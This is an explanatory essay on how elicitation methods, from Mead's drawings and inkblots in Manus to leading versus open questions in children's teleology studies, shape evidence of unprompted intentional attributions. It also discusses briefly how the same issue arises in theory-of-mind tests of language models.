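# Open-ended and question-based tests of whether AI systems attribute intentions unprompted

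## Unprompted attributions of intention and the ways of eliciting them

An intentional attribution describes something as having goals, wishes, beliefs or intentions. People constantly make such attributions about one another, and also about cars, storms and computer programs. Psychologists have studied this habit in children since the 1920s, and throughout that work their questions have risked suggesting the answer. A child who is asked whether the wind is angry may say yes, but this reveals little about whether the child would have thought so unprompted. Researchers who test AI systems now face the same difficulty.

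Suppose a boat has drifted from its mooring overnight. One person says that the knot slipped and the current carried the boat off. This is a mechanical description, which names only physical causes. Another says that the boat drifted off so that the ferry would have room to land. This is a teleological explanation, which accounts for a thing by what it is for, as in "rain is for watering plants". A third says that the boat wanted to get away from the harbour, which is an intentional attribution.

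Teleological and intentional descriptions often occur together, but they make different claims. Saying that rain is "for" the plants gives it a purpose without implying that it wishes them well, whereas saying that a boat wants to get away attributes a wish to it. Animism is a broader term that covers any treatment of inanimate things or natural events as alive or as having minds. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that a person may treat a river or a machine as alive without giving it a human psychology. A villager could therefore believe that a boat is alive and still explain its coming loose by the knot rather than by a wish to get away.

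Wording alone does not reliably show whether a speaker is attributing an intention. "The boat got away" has an active verb, and Freire and colleagues note that such verbs can lead readers to take the grammatical subject for an agent, as in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France". Yet the speaker may not mean that the subject is an agent. Margaret Mead, an American anthropologist who studied animism among children on the Pacific island of Manus, distinguished conventional wording from animistic thinking. *Феномен детского анимизма в исследованиях Маргарет Мид* (Дубовская and Мещеряков, 2013), a Russian-language digest of her 1932 paper, explains that an English-speaking child who calls a ship "she" is merely following the language, while a child who draws a steamer with a face and has it act like a person is thinking animistically. Calling a ship "she" is a conventional attribution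 because it repeats common usage or belief. An attribution is unprompted, or spontaneous, when neither the question nor the instructions suggested it. The two properties are independent, since a child can call a ship "she" without any encouragement.

### How much of the answer the procedure supplies

Elicitation is the procedure a researcher uses to get a response from a person or a system. Mead combined four kinds: direct questions, ambiguous stimuli, drawings, and observation of children who had not been given a task. These differ in how much of the answer they leave to the respondent.

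A direct question can supply nearly all of an attribution of intention. When a canoe had drifted from its place, Mead told the child that it was a bad canoe and invited agreement, so the child had only to accept or reject the accusation. This is a leading question, one whose wording presupposes or favours one kind of answer. A "yes" to it may show only acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a question states. "Did the knot slip, or did the boat want to leave?" is a forced choice, which allows only the answers listed, so a respondent who picks the intentional answer is picking one the researcher wrote. A researcher who asks "Why did the boat drift away?" requests a reason but doesn't suggest a culprit. The one advantage of direct questions over other methods is that a child who rejects the bad canoe, despite the leading wording, gives better evidence of not thinking animistically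 than a child who never brought the matter up.

An ambiguous stimulus is material that one can describe with or without agents, such as an inkblot or a film of moving triangles. The researcher presents it with a request like "What does this look like?" or "Describe what happens", and the respondent has to introduce any agents. Psychologists call such a task open-ended because it leaves the content of the response free. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of simple geometric shapes, and the viewers described a social scene with pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. These attributions count as unprompted because no instruction had mentioned fear, but the movements carried strong cues. Similarly, a film in which a boat repeatedly moves past an obstacle towards open water would draw more talk of wanting than one in which it floats straight downstream. Researchers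 therefore learn little from a single film unless they compare it with another that has fewer cues. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) used the Frith-Happé animations, a later set of films with moving triangles, to test AI models that take images as well as text.

In a drawing task, the researcher may supply only paper and a pencil. Mead had the oldest Manus children draw without specific instructions, according to *Manus*, an exhibition text on her fieldwork. A person drawing a harbour decides without prompting whether to give the boat a face. But Freire and colleagues observe that seeing a face in an ambiguous shape does not entail attributing a mind to it. The same caution surely applies to drawing a face, since boats in picture books often have one. The researcher will often have to ask what the picture shows, which reintroduces a question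 into the procedure.

When observing undirected activity, researchers deliberately supply nothing to prompt a response. For example, they wait until a boat drifts off while children are watching, and record whether anyone scolds it. This method yields little data because people usually say nothing about a boat. It also gives researchers little control, since no two children witness quite the same event and the researchers seldom know what the children heard from their parents the day before.

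### Spontaneous and prompted theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. In *Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence*, Gurney, Pynadath and Ustun (2024) distinguish between spontaneous and prompted theory of mind. In their example, a customer in a shop queue looks at the goods of the person in front and spontaneously supposes that he is celebrating a promotion. If a friend whispers that the purchase is wasteful, her reasoning is now prompted by an outside cue, though she may still reach the same view of the man. Gurney and colleagues then replace the customer with an AI shopping assistant and the friend with its developer. An assistant whose developer has primed it to think about budgets may spoil the celebration with a remark about money.

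They define spontaneous reasoning as unintentional, possibly uncontrollable mental processes that give rise to thoughts that seem to come without reason. They decided against the word "unprompted" because it "overemphasizes the role of otherwise unrelated stimuli". Their worry seems to be that "unprompted" defines a thought by the absence of a cue, and so emphasizes the cue in an account where it should play no part. They did want to emphasize the cue for the contrasting kind of reasoning, so they called it "prompted" rather than "deliberate" or "intentional".

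This objection is fair when applied to a theory of how minds work, but it matters less for a comparison of test procedures. Gurney and colleagues concede that cognitive science has no well-founded method for uncovering the spontaneous reasoning beneath a given thought. A researcher can therefore check whether her question contained an attribution, but not whether the respondent's attribution arose uncontrollably. "Unprompted" is a usable word as long as it describes the procedure and not the process inside the respondent.

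Even in that modest sense, it takes some care to establish that an attribution is unprompted, because prompts can be covert and unintended, as Gurney and colleagues stress. For example, a child who overhears two adults discussing the harm caused by somebody's bad behaviour may start to think about feelings just as if a parent had told her to.

### False-belief questions and looking-time tests

The central question of the classic theory of mind test contains a prompt of this kind. In the Sally-Anne task, a doll named Sally hides a marble in her basket and leaves the room. A second doll, Anne, moves the marble to her own box. When Sally returns, the researcher asks the child where Sally will look for it. Younger children name the box, but from about the age of four children name the basket. *Actions do not speak louder than words*, a paper on false-belief testing, describes this result as highly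 robust.

The question may help the child by directing attention to what Sally knows. It may also make the task harder, because the child has to guess what the adult wants and resist giving the marble's true location. Gurney and colleagues cite evidence that children with better inhibitory control do better on such tasks. Some psychologists concluded that spoken tasks had masked an ability that younger children already had, an argument set out in *Is implicit Theory of Mind real but hard to detect?* They wanted a test without a question, so they studied where infants look.

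In the best-known example, published by Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon in 2005, 15-month-olds watched an actor search for a toy that had moved in her absence. The infants looked longer when she searched the new location, which she could not have known about, than when she searched where she had left the toy. Onishi and Baillargeon interpreted the longer looks as surprise, and so as evidence that the infants expected her to act on her belief. Other tests record anticipation instead. Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007) showed two-year-olds a film in which a woman sits behind a panel with two windows, each above a box. A puppet hides a ball while she watches, then removes it while her back is turned. A light and a sound signal that she is about to reach, and an eye tracker records which window the child looks at first. Most of the 20 children in the analysis looked first at the window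 above the box where the woman should have expected the ball to be.

That finding has not held up. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), including two of the original researchers, tested 160 two-year-olds with nearly the same materials. Of the 49 who met the criteria for the main analysis, 22 looked to the correct side first, no better than chance. Even in the second warm-up film, where the woman had seen everything and children needed no notion of false belief to predict her reach, only 49 of 90 anticipated it correctly. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, had already failed twice to reproduce the effect, with samples of 48 and 78.

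A much larger project with many laboratories tested a simpler contrast, between an agent who knows where something is and one who does not. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, found that the glances of 703 adults differed between the two cases, but those of 521 toddlers did not. They leave open whether the toddlers lacked the ability or something in the task kept them from showing it. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, also say that infant tasks rarely allow researchers to tell whether a longer look indicates surprise, interest, confusion or preference.

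Free descriptions carry the same risk as looking-time tests. A researcher who asks no question suggests less to the respondent, but she also can't be sure that the respondent considered intentions at all. A witness who says that a boat's knot slipped may be unable to imagine the boat having wishes, or may just have found the knot more interesting.

### What "unprompted" can mean for a language model

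A language model is an AI system that learns to predict text and usually receives further training to act as an assistant. A child can remark on a drifting boat when nobody has spoken to her, but a language model in ordinary use writes nothing until it receives an input. Engineers call that input a prompt, so in their sense all of the model's output is prompted. For these systems, "unprompted" therefore has to mean that the input did not suggest the attribution. The input includes any standing instructions from a developer that the user never sees.

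Texts often suggest attributions in subtle ways, as Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) explain in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. People watching a scene choose what to attend to, but people reading a description treat every detail as somewhat relevant because they assume the writer mentioned it for a reason. In one of their examples, a false-belief test, a hard drive holds audio files but is "confusingly" labeled "video files". The engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label, so she should hold a true belief, but the word "confusingly" has already led the reader to expect her to be wrong.

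The drifting boat example has the same problem. "The boat slipped its mooring and made for open water" already hints at an escape, and a model that continues the story that way may only be matching the tone. "At six the boat lay at the post; at seven it lay two hundred metres downstream" hints at much less. If a model describes an escape in response to this plainer sentence, the attribution is more likely to be the model's own. Film and images avoid some of this problem, though Hu and colleagues do not expect them to remove the wider problems of what such tests measure.

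Gurney and colleagues argue that AI systems also receive prompts through their design, training and tasks. Rewording the input cannot remove these. They discuss ToMnet, a neural network trained to predict the behaviour of simple artificial agents by watching them. In effect, it could answer only one type of question and did so whenever it received data. A language model's training is far more varied, but it includes an enormous amount of human writing in which ships are "she" and storms are angry. A model's attribution can therefore follow convention even when the input did not suggest it. This does not disqualify the evidence from models, since children also pick up conventions from adults. But an input that suggests no intention rules out only the input itself as the source of the attribution.

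### Ability, habit and correctness

Reports about minds in machines often fail to distinguish whether a system can attribute intentions, whether it does so unprompted, and whether the attribution is correct. Each of these needs separate evidence.

Direct questions and false-belief tasks mainly test whether a system is able to attribute mental states. According to Hu and colleagues, even claims about this ability are ambiguous. "The model has theory of mind" may mean that its answers match people's answers, or that it reaches them by the same kind of computation. For comparison, they describe a program that looks up stored products and so gives the right numbers without having learned to multiply. They think most of the favourable evidence on language models concerns matching answers, while most of the unfavourable evidence comes from altered test items meant to expose a difference in computation.

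A system's ability to attribute intentions is weak evidence that it does so unprompted. Hu and colleagues report that language models often needed explicit cues, such as worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step, before they behaved as if they had a theory of mind. The work they review mostly covers models from the GPT-4 generation and earlier, so the finding may not hold for current systems, but it illustrates how a system can have an ability that it seldom uses unprompted. Only a test that does not itself supply the attribution can detect whether a system tends to make it unprompted.

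Whether an attribution of intention is correct depends on facts about the thing described, and evidence about the describer can't establish it. Heider and Simmel's viewers attributed fear to shapes that could feel none, but people don't regard this as a defect in the viewers. The cautious answer can also be wrong. If a thief untied a boat, a witness who said "somebody wanted that boat" correctly attributed an intention, while one who blamed a slipped knot was mistaken. Philosophers also disagree about what such a statement claims. Daniel Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires, and he argues that this is the most effective way to predict and explain some systems. A chess program may well be one of them, but an empty boat drifting on a current is not, because its course is easier to predict from the speed of the water than from any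 supposed desire.

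## Margaret Mead's comparison of four methods with children in Manus

Mead went to Manus in 1928 to find out whether children who grew up without schools or writing treated inanimate things as conscious, as psychologists had reported of Western children. In *The Child's Conception of the World*, the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget (1929) wrote that the youngest children treat everything as conscious, and that they later limit consciousness to things that can move, then to things that move of their own accord, and finally to animals. If this sequence comes from mental immaturity, children everywhere should begin with this animism and grow out of it.

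### Piaget's interview

Piaget knew that a careless question could produce an animistic answer. "What makes the sun move?" implies that something outside the sun pushes it, and a child who had imagined a living sun that moves itself may invent a myth about God or the wind in response. Asking in turn whether a fish, a bird, the sun, the clouds and the wind are alive can also distort the answers, because a child who starts by saying yes tends to keep saying it.

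Piaget didn't trust observation alone either. A child who thinks he is alone may ask a road roller whether it has flattened all the big stones, and an eavesdropper can't tell whether the child is playing or thinks the roller is a person. Piaget also thought children keep many of their explanations to themselves because they assume everybody shares them.

Piaget borrowed the clinical examination from psychiatry. The interviewer lets the child talk, forms a guess about what the child believes, and tests the guess by rewording the question or suggesting the opposite. Piaget modelled his questions on ones that children had asked unprompted. One child of six and a half, seeing a ball roll towards the observer, had asked, "Does it know you're there?" Piaget therefore considered it fair to ask other children whether a moving thing knows that it is moving.

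He then sorted the answers, discarding those given at random and the "suggested convictions", which a child adopts to satisfy the interviewer and soon drops when given a contrary suggestion. He was wary of romancing, where the child makes up a story without really believing it. He valued "spontaneous convictions", which the child had formed before the interview, and "liberated convictions", which the child reasoned out on the spot from their own ideas.

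All this sorting depends on the interviewer's judgement. Piaget thought a beginner needed at least a year of daily practice, and he published only a few lines from the many pages of notes he took in each case.

### Mead's design

Mead did not try to reproduce this interview. She spent about six months of 1928 and 1929 in Pere, a village of 210 people whose houses stood on piles in a lagoon, and learned the Manus language in about a month. Her husband, Reo Fortune, was studying the village's religion, which saved her much of the work of learning local customs. She published her results in 1932 as *An Investigation of the Thought of Primitive Children*.

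Дубовская and Мещеряков's Russian paraphrase, which follows that paper closely, puts the main group at 41 children, 22 aged roughly two to six and 19 aged six to twelve. Nobody knew their exact ages, so Mead estimated them from villagers' memories of who was older than whom.

Pere seemed a likely place to find animism because the adults believed that the spirits of the dead lived among them, punished their offences with illness and sometimes stole their belongings. If a stone fell in the bushes nearby, an adult would usually attribute it to a spirit.

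Mead observed the children in ordinary life, in houses and canoes, at ceremonies and at play. She noted what they asked adults and how they reacted to quarrels, illness, storms, shadows and echoes. Once she had seen a pattern several times, she stopped recording it in detail, but she analysed every response that departed from it and looked for a cause in the child's upbringing, intelligence or temperament.

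None of the children had used pencil and paper before. A child who finished a drawing, or got tired of it, brought it to Mead, who wrote the child's name, the date and the child's explanation in the corner. The older children insisted on explaining their work, while the younger ones often couldn't say what their scribbles were. Sources differ on how many drawings she collected. Дубовская and Мещеряков give about 32,000, a count they take from the paper, *Manus* gives nearly 35,000, and Mead's popular 1930 book, *Growing Up in New Guinea*, gives a round figure of 30,000.

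Mead used her own inkblots, which were blue on white and about an inch and a half across at their widest. She showed them one at a time, asked what each looked like, and wrote down the answer without comment. If a child hesitated, she offered only general encouragement.

In her remaining method, she talked with the children about six situations she thought might provoke animistic answers. They involved a canoe that had drifted away, a set of glass wind chimes, a dancing paper doll, a pencil that had produced a poor drawing, a typewriter, and Japanese paper flowers that open in water.

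### Her rule for conventional speech

Mead did not accept speech or behaviour as sufficient evidence of animism if it strictly followed the adults' language or beliefs. Under this rule, the steamer with a face counts as evidence, but an English-speaking child's use of "she" for a ship does not.

Some cases in Manus were harder to judge. A child might announce that the spirit of one man's dead wife had married another spirit the night before. Mead did not count this, because the child was repeating gossip from adults, who got such news through mediums. She would have counted a child who saw spirits, talked to them, called on them for his own purposes or elaborated the idea of them.

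She judged children's speech to and about animals in the same way. Adults called a pig by its name when they fed it, so a child who did the same was only copying them. Dogs had no names and never came up in conversation, and adults managed them with kicks, cuffs and guttural noises. A child who spoke to a dog or remarked on its feelings had gone beyond custom, so Mead would have counted the remark as animism. This stretches the word, since a dog is alive. A child who says that the dog wants its dinner is attributing a wish to it but is not mistaken about what kind of thing it is.

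Mead's rule guards against mistaking a habit of speech for a belief, but it also makes a negative result more likely. She writes that the children were as sure as the adults that spirits existed. One boy saw no use in talking to his guardian spirit, because a spirit "only hears if he's right beside you". He was reasoning about what an invisible being could hear, which looks very much like attributing a mind to it. His remark doesn't count under the rule, because the adults also believed that spirits hear only within a certain range.

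Mead's method was also uneven because she discounted animistic remarks that followed adult custom but had no matching rule for matter-of-fact remarks that did the same. Manus speakers did not describe canoes as wanting or fleeing anything, so a Manus child who says only that the canoe drifted may be following the language, just as the English child does with "she".

### What the children did and drew

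Mead found no child who personified a dog, a fish, a bird, the sun, the moon, the wind or the stars. She reports that a Manus child thought the moon could not see because "it has no eyes". The children also did not use the supernatural to explain a drifting canoe, a missing object or a noise with no obvious source. Adults feared that a reflection in fresh water would leave part of the soul in the power of a demon, but the children liked to lean over the side of a canoe and watch their faces change.

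There were few exceptions. One child had talked to his guardian spirit, and the other children did not consider him quite normal. Mead once saw children grabbing each other and shouting that they were a *tchinal*, a land devil that eats people. The children already knew the figure, because adults used these devils to frighten them away from distant places. They were also plainly playing. When Mead questioned a girl who was pretending to grate coconuts, the girl told her "this is our lie". Mead's question resolved the same doubt that Piaget had about the child and the road roller.

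The drawings gave the same result. Дубовская and Мещеряков report that in the whole collection no animal behaved like a person, no object came to life and the sun and moon had no human features. The children drew fights, ball games, canoe races and people catching turtles and sharks. About half a dozen drawings showed spirits, but they looked no different from people, and when a child's drawing of a person went wrong, the child often called it a *tchinal*. Nobody drew a skull, although the skull of a guardian spirit hung from the rafters of nearly every house.

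A small number of people made the 32,000 drawings. If the 41 children had made all of them, they would have averaged about 780 each, but teenagers made some. If one boy draws hundreds of canoes, those drawings provide little more evidence about animism than the first dozen. This repetition matters when judging how much a count of zero proves.

The drawings are also weak evidence about belief in spirits. The children accepted that spirits existed but hardly ever drew them, so leaving something out of a drawing need not mean they didn't believe in it. The plain suns and moons are more informative, because the children did draw these and could have given them faces.

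Most of the children sincerely tried to work out what the inkblot was, and some pointed to the part that had convinced them. Others lost interest and rotated through the same answers, such as dog, pig and man. The smallest group looked around and named whatever they saw, such as a pot. Mead describes the replies as flat statements like "It's a cloud", with no plot. Only one or two adolescent boys, who were thinking about the foreign places where they would work, gave answers like a motor car or a telephone.

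Her question probably contributed to this flatness. A child could fully answer "What does it look like?" with "a pig" and say nothing about what the pig wanted. Asking children to describe what was happening in the blot would have left more room for intentions, though it would also have hinted that something was happening.

### The six situations

Дубовская and Мещеряков give Mead's remark about the bad canoe as a question that invites agreement, but in her book Mead gives it as a statement, "It's a bad canoe to float away".

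The paper lists the replies of seven girls aged three to six. Five said no, then explained that nobody had tied the canoe up, that nobody had tied it properly, or that the pole holding it had slipped out. The sixth didn't say no, but called the boy responsible stupid for fastening it badly. The seventh said that she could fasten a canoe and he could not. The boys' answers were essentially the same.

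When a child was unhappy with a drawing, Mead asked whether the pencil was a bad one that did not do good work. None of the children accepted the excuse, and they all attributed the failure to themselves.

In the other situations, Mead suggested less of the answer to the child. The wind chimes were small rectangles of glass hung on cords, with sheets of paper attached to catch the breeze. Mead tried to connect them with the local *ramus*, charms that make other people give you what you ask for, but the children ignored this hint and investigated the noise. Five- and six-year-olds typically explained that the wind turned the paper, the paper shook the cords and the pieces of glass struck one another. Younger children gave a shorter version of this explanation.

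The dancing doll was a paper figure worked by strings. Some of the youngest children copied its loose movements for a minute before pointing out that someone was pulling the string, and the older ones immediately wanted to pull it themselves. The typewriter fascinated the children from the beginning, and they would stand around it for an hour trying to understand it. From about age five or six, they could follow the action from the key to the lever, the ribbon and the printed mark. Younger children preferred to watch without comment.

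Mead told the children to watch closely because something very important was about to happen, then dropped a paper flower, folded tightly into a ball, into a bowl of water. The younger children said water got inside and made it bigger, like a hibiscus. The older ones said the paper was twisted and the water loosened it. Mead noted that these children spent their lives on the water and understood its effects much better than Western children.

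The last four situations show that the children were good at mechanics, but a correct mechanical account does not rule out animism. Somebody who knows how the wind rattles chimes may still think the wind means to do it. Asking whether the wind knows it is blowing, as Piaget might have, would have tested this directly.

### How much a refusal is worth

In the canoe and pencil answers, the children rejected an animistic suggestion from an adult. Such a refusal is normally stronger evidence than agreement, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 95 out of 100 animistic children would agree that the canoe was bad, and that 60 out of 100 children with no animistic beliefs would agree just to be polite. A yes is then only about 1.6 times as likely from an animistic child as from a child without animistic beliefs. A no is eight times as likely from a child who is not animistic, because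 40 of those children would say no, compared with 5 of the animistic children.

The advantage disappears if the children enjoy contradicting people. If, for example, only 50 of the 100 animistic children and 20 of the 100 others would agree, a no is 1.6 times as likely from a child who is not animistic (80 against 50). A yes is 2.5 times as likely from an animistic child (50 against 20), so acceptance is now the better evidence.

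The children of Pere may well have been like this. Mead describes them as "acting contra-suggestibly" when they rejected the supernatural, and says that they loved arguing over facts. When her young table boy remarked that she had made a can of fruit last for two meals, the cook denied that she had ever done so. Everyone in the house joined in, and they argued for forty-five minutes until the cook proposed an experiment with another can. Children who would argue like this about a can of fruit might also dispute a remark about a canoe, regardless of what they believed.

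Still, besides contradicting her, all seven girls mentioned the mooring or the person who had failed to secure it. Piaget advised interviewers to probe around a doubtful answer to see whether it was rooted in the child's other ideas, and these answers clearly were. He also warned that resistance to pressure does not prove conviction, because a romancing child defends his story harder when someone objects. That warning hardly applies here, because all seven replies were short and concerned the same mooring.

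A bigger problem is that the children probably knew what had happened. Mead repeated the conversation on different occasions, and in the paper she used the name Popoli for whichever child had really left the canoe unsecured. Even an animistic child who knew that Popoli had forgotten to tie the knot would have blamed him. The pencil test has a similar weakness, because the child had just watched his own hand make the drawing.

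The word "bad" is also ambiguous. A canoe can be bad because it leaks and a pencil because it is blunt, so even a child who agreed with Mead might have meant only that the object worked poorly. Blaming the canoe was also not the local form of animism, since an adult in Pere would have suspected a spirit instead. The refusals are good evidence that these children didn't readily blame objects, but weaker evidence that they saw no minds in nature.

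### Language, upbringing and two rival explanations

Mead concluded that Manus children were less animistic than Manus adults, the reverse of what researchers had reported in the West. She argued that because the direction of the difference varied between societies, the cause had to be culture, not immaturity.

Mead considered two explanations. The first is that everyone tends towards both animism and practical observation of cause and effect, and upbringing suppresses one of these tendencies. On this view, Western education suppresses animism, while Manus education discourages practical observation, so people there become more animistic as they grow up. The second is that only some people have an animistic tendency. They would have influenced language and institutions, from which Western children absorb animistic ideas before later education partly corrects them.

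Mead's closing remark on the first explanation was that it gives culture a suppressing and uncreative role, and Дубовская and Мещеряков infer from this that she preferred the second. They add that she paid far more attention to the second. The second explanation also fits her findings better, because if every mind had an animistic tendency and Manus education did nothing to restrain it, the youngest children should have shown at least a little of it.

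Much of her case for the second explanation rests on language. Manus has one pronoun for "he", "she" and "it", and Mead called the language bare of imagery. The hundreds of texts Fortune recorded contained only three similes. Speakers did not use verbs for human actions to describe things. In Mead's words, the moon "shines" but "never smiles, hides, marches, flirts, peeps". English-speaking children, by contrast, hear songs and rhymes in which the moon does most of these things.

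Upbringing had a similar effect. UEFAP's *The Early Education of Manus Children*, an extract from Mead's writing, describes babies who sit in the bow of a canoe with nothing to hold them in, while the mother punts from the stern about ten feet away. By the age of two or three, children had to know how fire and water behave and how to judge distances, and adults punished them for clumsiness. Adults told them no stories because they believed that children disliked legends. Girls received religious instruction only at puberty, and boys often after it.

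These facts make her explanation plausible, but a study of one village can't show which of them mattered, because the children had a literal language, strict physical training and no fairy tales all at once. Mead acknowledged in her paper that a single study in one culture could support only the negative conclusion that immaturity does not explain animism. Two years earlier, however, she had declared in *Growing Up in New Guinea* that personalising the universe is "not inherent in child thought", which goes well beyond showing that it was absent in Pere.

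### Objections and later studies

Mead made the observations, decided which remarks merely followed custom and recorded what the drawings meant, so her judgement affected all of the results. She also investigated only the departures from a pattern, which could have biased the results, since an odd temperament or upbringing is easy to find when one looks for it. According to *Manus*, the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber complained in a 1931 review of her book that it had too little ethnographic data to support its conclusions.

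Evidence from a single village can still count against a theory of invariant stages. Schwartz (1976), in *Socialization as Cultural Communication*, argues that any such theory is "fatally vulnerable to citation of a single exception", and he counts Mead's paper as a pioneering case. But the exception has to be secure, and Mead's is not, because she compared Manus children with Western children whom other researchers had questioned differently. The difference between the groups could therefore come from the children or from the methods.

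An anecdote in Mead's own book adds to this doubt. An adult scolds a Western child for tearing the cover off a book and asks how the child would like to have its skin pulled off. Mead has the child answer scornfully that "books can't feel". If Western children also reject such suggestions, the refusals in Pere may not distinguish Manus children from them. Mead would have needed to make the same suggestions about the canoe and the pencil to American children to find out.

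Wayne Dennis later published a study of Zuni and Hopi children (1943), and Gustav Jahoda published one of Ga, Ewe and Fante children in Ghana (1958). Дубовская and Мещеряков quote Jahoda and Krewer, who wrote in a later history that the many replications inspired by Piaget, including these two, had generally not supported Mead's radically negative conclusions. Jahoda was therefore partly judging his own work. He had been more reserved in *Child Animism* (1958), a critical survey of the cross-cultural research, whose abstract calls the status of the whole concept "somewhat uncertain".

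Findings of animism among children in Arizona and Ghana count against Mead's preferred explanation, though they do not show that she was wrong about Pere. If children in many unrelated societies are animistic, animism is more likely to be a common tendency that some upbringings suppress than a peculiarity that each society inherited from a few of its members. The strength of this evidence depends on how the later researchers questioned the children. Studies in Piaget's tradition would have relied largely on asking whether things are alive or conscious, and Piaget himself warned that a series of such questions can lead a child to say yes to everything. Mead's methods, however, risked missing beliefs that the children had no occasion to express. A fair test would have used both approaches with the same children, but Mead left Pere without asking them Piaget's questions.

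## How question wording changes children's answers about purpose

Mead's remark about the bad canoe gave children a statement to accept or reject, but a question can steer them without stating anything. "What is rain for?" presupposes that rain has a purpose, so a child who thinks that rain just falls has to reject the question to say so. "Why is there rain?" can be answered with a purpose ("so the plants can drink") or a cause ("because the clouds got too heavy"). The psychologist Deborah Kelemen has relied heavily on the first wording, and she acknowledges its presupposition in *Function, goals and intention* (1999), where she describes "what's that for?" as a query which assumes that the object's function can explain it.

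Demand characteristics are features of a study that lead participants to give the answers they think the researcher wants. Halls, Ainsworth and Oliver (2018), in *Young children's impressionable use of teleology*, argue that the word "for" has this effect. They compare this to an older dispute about Piaget's tests of whether children realise that a quantity stays the same when its appearance changes. In 1974, McGarrigle and Donaldson reframed some of those tests to make them less misleading, and children did considerably better.

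An adult who asks "What is rain for?" implies that rain has a purpose. A child may take the question at face value and look for one, even if she isn't trying to please the adult. Halls and colleagues told children that there were no right answers, which may reduce the wish to please but does not remove the presupposition from the question.

### Purposes for clouds and tigers

Kelemen (1999), in *The scope of teleological thinking in preschool children*, showed 16 four- and five-year-olds and 16 university students photographs of 22 things, including a clock, a lion and a cloud. A puppet king asked what each thing was for, and in a separate session asked the same about one of its parts. To make the question easy to refuse, Kelemen told the children that the puppet was not very smart and sometimes asked silly questions, and let them practise on "Where do you switch the dog on?". They could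 also say they didn't know.

The children named a purpose for about 65% of artefacts, 55% of organisms and 65% of natural objects, according to values that Halls and colleagues read from her graphs. They said mountains were "to climb", clouds were "for rain" and a lion was "to go in the zoo". The adults readily gave purposes for clocks and beaks, but much less often for lions and mountains.

Kelemen concluded that young children's teleology is "promiscuous", meaning that they explain all kinds of things by their purpose until they learn scientific explanations. In her account, this habit grows out of children's understanding of agents. They see people use objects to reach goals, and when they have no better explanation for a cloud, they treat it as something somebody made for a purpose. If she is right, the answer "clouds are for rain" is indirect evidence that the child assumes a maker with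 intentions.

The equal figures for artefacts and natural objects are less striking than they look, partly because two of the six artefacts were obscure instruments with invented names, the "myometer" and the "tryogaster". The children gave purposes for these only 31% of the time, against 75% for the familiar artefacts. The only natural objects were a mountain and a cloud, so the figure for natural objects is based on 32 answers.

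The option to refuse may also have worked less well than Kelemen hoped. She points out that 63% of the children said "I don't know" at least once, which shows they could withhold an answer. But a child who doesn't know what a tryogaster is for has still accepted that it is for something. Only "that's a silly question" rejects the premise, and just five of the 16 children said it. Those five gave purposes for whole living things as often as the adults did (34% in both groups). They may have been more advanced in their thinking, or the only ones who felt free to contradict the question.

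The psychologist Frank Keil had argued that children are selective from an early age about what they explain by purpose, doing so for artefacts and the parts of living things but not for rocks. He asked children whether something was green because "it helps there to be more of them" or because tiny parts mixed together to give the colour. Second-grade children, aged about seven, preferred the first explanation for plants and the second for emeralds, while kindergarten children showed no preference.

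Kelemen objects that people say "it helps there to be more of them" almost only about living things. Keil's children may therefore have matched the phrase to the plant without thinking about purpose. The wording of the questions could have made Keil's children look more selective about purpose than they were, and Kelemen's look less selective.

### Asking the same children both ways

Halls and colleagues tested the effect of wording directly by interviewing 66 children aged five to eight, from three classes in one English primary school. They asked about darkness, day, light, night, rain, rainbows, snow, storms, waterfalls and waves. Each child answered a leading question, "What is X for?", about five of these topics and an open question, "Why is there X?", about the other five, with a short drawing game in between. Half of the children answered the leading questions first, and the researchers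 randomised the order of topics.

An answer counted as causal even if the science was wrong, as in "It snows because the clouds get cold and all smushed up together". The third category covered descriptions, irrelevant remarks and "I don't know". Multiplying out the published percentages gives these counts:

| Wording | Purpose | Cause | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What is X for?" | 264 (80%) | 26 (8%) | 40 (12%) | 330 |
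| "Why is there X?" | 193 (58%) | 105 (32%) | 32 (10%) | 330 |

The effect of wording was large and very unlikely to be due to chance (F(1,63) = 44.57, p < .001). Halls and colleagues also report teleological rates of 92.1% and 68.2%, but they seem to have calculated these by subtracting the percentage of causal answers from 100%, which counts every "I don't know" as a purpose. Among answers that gave either a purpose or a cause, the rates were 91% and 65%.

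The open question brought out four times as many causal explanations, so some children who could offer a cause had not done so when asked what the thing was for. The "neither" column hardly changed, so the open question did not simply leave more children without an answer. An earlier dissertation, *What is it for?* (Halls, 2014), found a similar pattern among 24 children aged four and five, who gave only purposes in reply to the leading question but both purposes and causes in reply to the open one.

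Leading questions may also affect the answers to later questions. Children who began with "What is X for?" gave causes in reply to 26% of the later open questions, compared with 38% for children who began with the open questions. This difference could be due to chance (p = .093 for the interaction), but with 33 children in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

Even so, most answers to the neutral wording named a purpose. The leading question exaggerated the children's teleology but did not create it.

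The topic mattered at least as much as the wording. When children answered open questions with either a purpose or a cause, they gave a purpose 87.5% of the time for waterfalls, 82% for night, 63% for rain, 32% for storms and 25% for rainbows. Each figure is based on 18 to 38 answers, and only waterfalls, storms and rainbows differed significantly from the average. Still, whether a researcher asked about waterfalls and night or about storms and rainbows would determine whether children seemed promiscuous or selective in attributing purpose. Halls and colleagues infer that children's ideas about nature are a collection of fragments rather than a single theory that everything has a purpose.

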